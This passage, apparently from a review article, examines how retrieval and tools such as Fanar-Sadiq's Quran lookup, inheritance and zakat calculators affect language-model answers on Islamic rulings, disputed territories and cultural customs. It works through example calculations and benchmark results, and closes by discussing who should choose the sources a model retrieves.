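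Questions about Quran verses require less judgement. When a user asks for verse 2:255, a program finds chapter 2, verse 255 in the database and copies it. For questions that involve counting, such as how many verses a section contains, a small model translates the question into a database query. With five worked examples in its input, this model correctly answered all 62 test questions about finding verses and 70 of 74 counting questions. Fanar's general model correctly answered 59 and 62, respectively. GPT-5 wrote the reference queries, so any mistakes it made could affect these scores.

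A model may also quote a Qur'anic verse in the middle of a ruling. Fanar-Sadiq checks finished answers for text that resembles the Qur'an, compares it with the stored verses while allowing for small differences, and replaces misquotations with the verified text. Abbas and colleagues don't report a separate score for this check.

The nearest evidence comes from *Muslim* (2026), which describes an Arabic voice assistant. Its program for recognising recited verses was right in 122 of 124 test cases. In both failures, one wrong word had turned the input into an exact match for a different verse. A program that replaces quotations could make the same mistake and insert a correctly worded verse unrelated to the answer.

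Short quotations are a particular risk because they can match more than one verse. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) reports that 1,030 of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses (16.5%) share their first four words with at least one other verse. Of these, 88 begin with "O you who believe". When verses share an opening, the voice assistant asks the user to continue reciting. Fanar-Sadiq's check also uses verse references, which should help when the answer includes one.

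Any such check also needs an accurate copy of the text. *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) reports that in 2008 Google's top results for Qur'an verses contained spelling mistakes. The Tanzil project, which released its digital Qur'an that year, compared earlier digital copies, checked the result against grammar rules and then verified it by hand.

A model may correctly quote a verse that differs from the reference answer. In an example from *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026), Fanar was asked which verse makes fasting obligatory and answered 2:185, while the reference answer was 2:183. Verse 2:183 is more explicit, but both command fasting, so a test that accepts only one is too strict here.

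### Dividing an estate

Suppose a woman dies and leaves 176,000 riyals, and her only surviving relatives are her husband, her mother and one daughter. The classifier should send a question about this estate to the inheritance calculator, which has 27 input fields for the relatives and other details. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, then works out the shares:

1. It assigns the fixed shares. The husband gets 1/4 because his wife had a child, the mother gets 1/6, and an only daughter without brothers gets 1/2. Together these make 11/12.
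2. It looks for relatives on the father's side who would inherit the rest, in a fixed order of priority. Here there are none.
3. It returns the remaining 1/12 to the heirs who have fixed shares. If the shares had added up to more than the whole estate, it would have reduced them all in proportion.

Schools disagree about whether a husband or wife may receive part of the returned surplus. If the husband may not, he keeps 1/4, and the mother and daughter divide the other 3/4 in the ratio of their fixed shares, 1 to 3. If he may, all three shares grow in proportion.

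| Heir | Fixed share | Husband gets none of the surplus | Husband gets part of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husband | 1/4 | 44,000 | 48,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| Daughter | 1/2 | 99,000 | 96,000 |

In disputed cases like this one, the calculator returns both distributions and links each to its school. An ordinary RAG system that retrieved a page from only one school would give only that school's distribution, with a citation that fully supported it.

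The calculator's answer still depends on what the user enters. If the woman also had a brother whom the user forgot to mention, he would inherit the remaining 1/12, about 14,667 riyals, and there would be no surplus to dispute. The family's country matters too. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), which describes another inheritance system, notes that the rules differ between civil codes as well as schools. Fanar-Sadiq's calculator covers only Sunni law, so it can't be relied on for a Shia family.

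The zakat calculator gives a single answer on a point where scholars differ. People owe 2.5% of their savings and similar assets once these reach a threshold, which can be the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. The calculator uses whichever is lower, on the view that this benefits the poor. If gold cost $100 a gram and silver $1, someone with $3,000 would owe $75 by the silver threshold ($595) and nothing by the gold one ($8,500), but the published procedure calculates only the $75. The calculator could easily show both results, as the inheritance calculator does.

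To test the inheritance calculator, Abbas and colleagues collected 887 fatwas, or religious opinions, from IslamWeb, a website that also uses Fanar-Sadiq. Using GPT-5 to judge the results, they found that the calculator matched the fatwas in 802 of the 883 cases that could be assessed, or 90.8%. A different procedure for extracting and judging the cases, also based on GPT-5, gave 84.5%. The true accuracy is therefore uncertain by at least several percentage points, and the fatwas reflect one website's choices in disputed cases.

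### Fanar-Sadiq's results

Abbas and colleagues compared the whole system against its own language model and against commercial models on five tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Fanar-27B alone | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| QIAS (inheritance) | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
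| IslamTrust (ethics) | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| IslamicFaithQA (short answers) | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (law and finance) | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

Fanar-Sadiq scored 14 points higher than its own model and came close to much larger commercial models. However, the commercial models had no search or other tools, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do as complete products.

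The gain over Fanar-27B is also hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues' report on Fanar 2.0 lists the model's PalmX score without tools as 85.4%, compared with 72.5% here, so differences in test procedure may explain most of the improvement on that test. With the higher figure, the average gain would be about 11.5 points. On IslamicFaithQA, the same model scored 57.3% with Bhatia and colleagues' agentic system, which searched only the Qur'an. Repeated searching may therefore account for about half of Fanar-Sadiq's gain there.

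GPT-4.1 judged the answers to IslamicFaithQA and FatwaQA, and its instructions are a poor fit for questions on which schools disagree. It was instructed to reject any answer that contradicts the reference. One example of a wrong answer in the instructions gives the correct names of Barack Obama's daughters but adds that another pair is possible. Rejecting that answer makes sense for a question about names, but an answer that correctly reports two schools' rulings could fail for the same reason. The system's scores might have been higher or lower with a judge that could recognize legitimate disagreements.

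The inheritance result is the most surprising, since the system has a calculator for this task and still scored more than 20 points below GPT-5. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format is part of the reason. Even when the calculator gets the shares right, the system can match them to the wrong option. This is plausible, but they don't report how many errors arose this way. Having a program compare the calculated shares with the options would show how much the format contributed.

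Commercial models can evidently do many of these calculations unaided. *MAWARITH* (2026) provides 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases for training and testing models, and a score that covers each stage of the reasoning. In a test of six models, a commercial one scored about 90%, while every open model scored below 50%. Calculators are therefore most useful to teams that rely on smaller open models. They also let a scholar inspect the rules, which is impossible with a model's weights.

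The system that came first in the 2026 QIAS competition used a calculator to generate a large collection of solved cases. For each new question, a retriever found the most similar cases for the language model to follow.

### What a routing error costs

All these methods depend on the classifier sending each question to the right place. Fanar-Sadiq's classifier uses a language model to assign a question type and a confidence score. If the confidence is below 0.5 or the output is unusable, the classifier instead compares the question's embedding with those of example questions.

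The classifier was right on 90.1% of 705 real user questions. With instructions alone, GPT-5 scored 89.3% and Gemini 89.7%, a difference of only three to six questions. The test is slightly easier than real use because it leaves out questions on which the annotators reached no majority.

If r is the share of questions that the system routes correctly, a its accuracy on those and b its accuracy on the rest, then

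overall accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · b

With r = 0.901, this gives:

| Accuracy after correct routing | Accuracy after wrong routing | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 86.0% |

If every wrongly routed question gets a wrong answer, the score can't exceed 90.1%, even with perfect tools. In practice, the system still answers some of these questions correctly, for example when it treats a question about general Islamic knowledge as one about a ruling.

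On the Fanar platform, another classifier first decides whether a question concerns Islam, with a recall of 92.4%. If an error at either step always led to a wrong answer, and the errors were independent, the ceiling would fall to 0.924 × 0.901, or about 83%.

The same formula gives an overall accuracy of about 88% on inheritance questions if the calculator is right 90.8% of the time and accuracy on wrongly routed questions matches that of Fanar-27B alone (63.5%). The actual score is 72.2%, which routing errors at the average rate can't explain. The system probably loses more accuracy when it extracts the details of the case or chooses an option, although the two inheritance tests may differ in difficulty.

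Users rated only 6,441 answers across roughly 1.9 million uses of the service, and liked 77.4% of those. Most users can't tell whether a ruling leaves out another school's view.

### Territories that several states claim

Territorial disputes have no agreed rules that developers could turn into a calculator. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measures how retrieved passages change models' answers about these disputes. Its test, BordIRlines, uses a list of 251 disputed territories from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023). The test has 720 questions in 49 languages, mostly those of the countries involved. For each question, a model reads ten Wikipedia passages and chooses which country the territory belongs to.

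Let C be how often a model names the controlling country when the question is in that country's language, and N how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. Then

bias = 100 × (C − N) / N

A bias of zero means that the language of the question makes no difference. If a model names the controlling country 80% of the time in that country's language and 64% of the time in the other languages, the bias is 25.

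| Passages | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Command-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3 | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.2 |
| In the question's language | 12.4 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 12.9 |
| In English only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| In English and all the claimants' languages | 2.4 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| In a language other than the question's | 4.7 | −4.5 | −9.0 | −0.8 |

Without retrieved passages, all four models tended to favour the country whose language the user was writing in. Passages in all the relevant languages reduced this bias in every model. Passages in another language reversed it in three, which is good evidence that models' answers reflect the viewpoint of the passages they are given.

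Search can also make answers less consistent. GPT-4o gave the same answer in different languages 82.7% of the time without retrieved passages and 76.9% of the time with passages in the question's language. The figure was 85.2% with passages in all the relevant languages and 90.1% with English passages alone. But consistent answers aren't necessarily fair, because a system that gave everyone the English Wikipedia's account would score well even if that account were one-sided.

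The Spratly Islands show how the language of the passages changes individual answers. This is the country that GPT-4o named:

| Passages | Questions in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Vietnam | China | China |
| In the question's language | Vietnam | China | China |
| In English and all the claimants' languages | Vietnam | Vietnam | China |
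| In English only | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam |

The model could take a side even when a passage was neutral. One English passage only lists the administrative district to which each country assigns the islands. When the researchers asked for explanations in English with citations, the model used it to support Vietnam's claim if the question was in Vietnamese and China's if the question was in simplified Chinese.

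When asked whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, GPT-4o mini answered "Russia" in English, Russian and Ukrainian without retrieved passages, but "Ukraine" in all three languages whenever it had them. Most of the relevant passages supported Ukraine's claim. A collection built from Russian government pages might well have produced the opposite answer.

The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o classified only about a fifth of the retrieved passages as dealing with ownership. A bigger limitation is that BordIRlines requires a single country as the answer. A careful encyclopedia article would state who controls the territory, who else claims it and on what grounds, but the test gives no credit for such an answer.

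One remedy is to have the model weigh opposing arguments before it answers. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), this raised GPT-4o's two consistency scores on the same territories by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary RAG. Answers also score higher for naming the controlling country, so developers who want the answer to describe the dispute would need a different test.

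### Customs and stereotypes

Questions about customs often have a usual answer within one country, but the collection may not contain it. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared a curated knowledge base with web search. The knowledge base combined four existing sources with about 468,000 entries, including summaries of Wikipedia articles, names of dishes and landmarks, and customs described on TikTok and Reddit. The researchers tested it with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, but could test web search only with Gemini.

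Gemini did best with web search on about 34,000 English questions about daily life in ten countries. On the questions about Ethiopia, it got 74.2% right with search, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 60.3% with neither. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, and the options included "coffee" and "Real Madrid". Gemini chose "Real Madrid" without search and the correct answer, "coffee", with it. The answer refers to a club called Ethiopian Coffee.

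The knowledge base helped GPT-4o mini on these questions, but even the best version of the knowledge base brought no statistically significant gain across the three models. Many of the needed facts were missing, and retrieved passages often matched the country but not the situation in the question. About a quarter of the entries from TikTok and Reddit were about the United States.

Another test described a person with a trait such as "a fighter" and asked which of four nationalities the person had. The correct answer was that it was impossible to tell, but Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than without it. Many web pages repeat stereotypes, and a model may treat them as evidence.

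Finally, the researchers had Gemini write stories set in each country, such as one about a guest arriving for dinner. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, without knowing which method had produced them. Ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with web search, with the knowledge base or with neither (p = 0.827). The study was large enough to detect a modest effect, so this is fairly good evidence that retrieval did little to improve the stories overall. With search, Gemini sometimes wrote a summary of the results instead of a story, and raters marked these summaries down. Search might have done better otherwise.

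The study used small models from 2024, and all the questions and stories were in English, so it can't show how well search handles customs that vary among speakers of Arabic or Swahili. For factual questions about a country, though, the results give developers a good reason to add web search to a curated collection.

### Who should choose the sources

If retrieved passages can change which country a model names, whoever chooses the passages has considerable power over its answers. Some people would have a state choose them, while others would leave the choice to religious authorities, a community or an open search engine.

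One argument for relying on the state is independence. Qatar's communications ministry funded the first version of Fanar to develop what Abbas and colleagues call sovereign AI. In their report on Fanar 2.0, they argue that running every component themselves lets them follow national values, control their data and change culturally sensitive parts without waiting for a foreign company. A government is also the best source for its own laws and benefits. But it is a party to its own territorial disputes, and its citizens may disagree on what the national values are.

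Fanar's moderation filter illustrates the last problem. It scores answers for cultural alignment as well as safety. In one published example, a recipe for Caribbean rum cake is rated safe but culturally misaligned. Many Muslims would object to the rum, but an Arabic-speaking Christian might want the recipe. Human annotators agreed only moderately on these scores, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

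Religious scholars have a stronger claim over rulings, since they are trained to weigh conflicting texts and can ask about a person's circumstances. Abbas and colleagues accept this and state that Fanar-Sadiq doesn't replace qualified scholars or issue binding fatwas. But it is difficult to decide which scholars to rely on, because a collection approved by one school could leave out another school's rulings, and users would have no sign that anything was missing.

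Supporters of community control can point out that people who live with a custom know it better than officials do. Li and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its editors must follow a neutrality rule. Such editing works only where enough people take part, and the Greenlandic edition closed partly because too few did.

An open search doesn't need a committee to approve sources, and it can cover subjects a committee would not think to include, such as every football club in Ethiopia. It also lets users find views that their government or clergy would leave out. But a search company decides how to rank the pages, usually without publishing its method, and the results can favour Western sources or repeat stereotypes.

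A system that already sorts questions by type could use different sources for each type, such as government pages for benefits, texts from several named schools for religious rulings, and open search for sports teams and food. For a disputed territory, it could retrieve sources from every claimant and attribute each claim in the answer. Publishing the source list for each type would let outsiders object to omissions.

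Someone would still have to decide whose views to include. Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator shows answers from different Sunni schools side by side but none from Shia law, so a Shia user could receive two labelled answers that don't apply to them.
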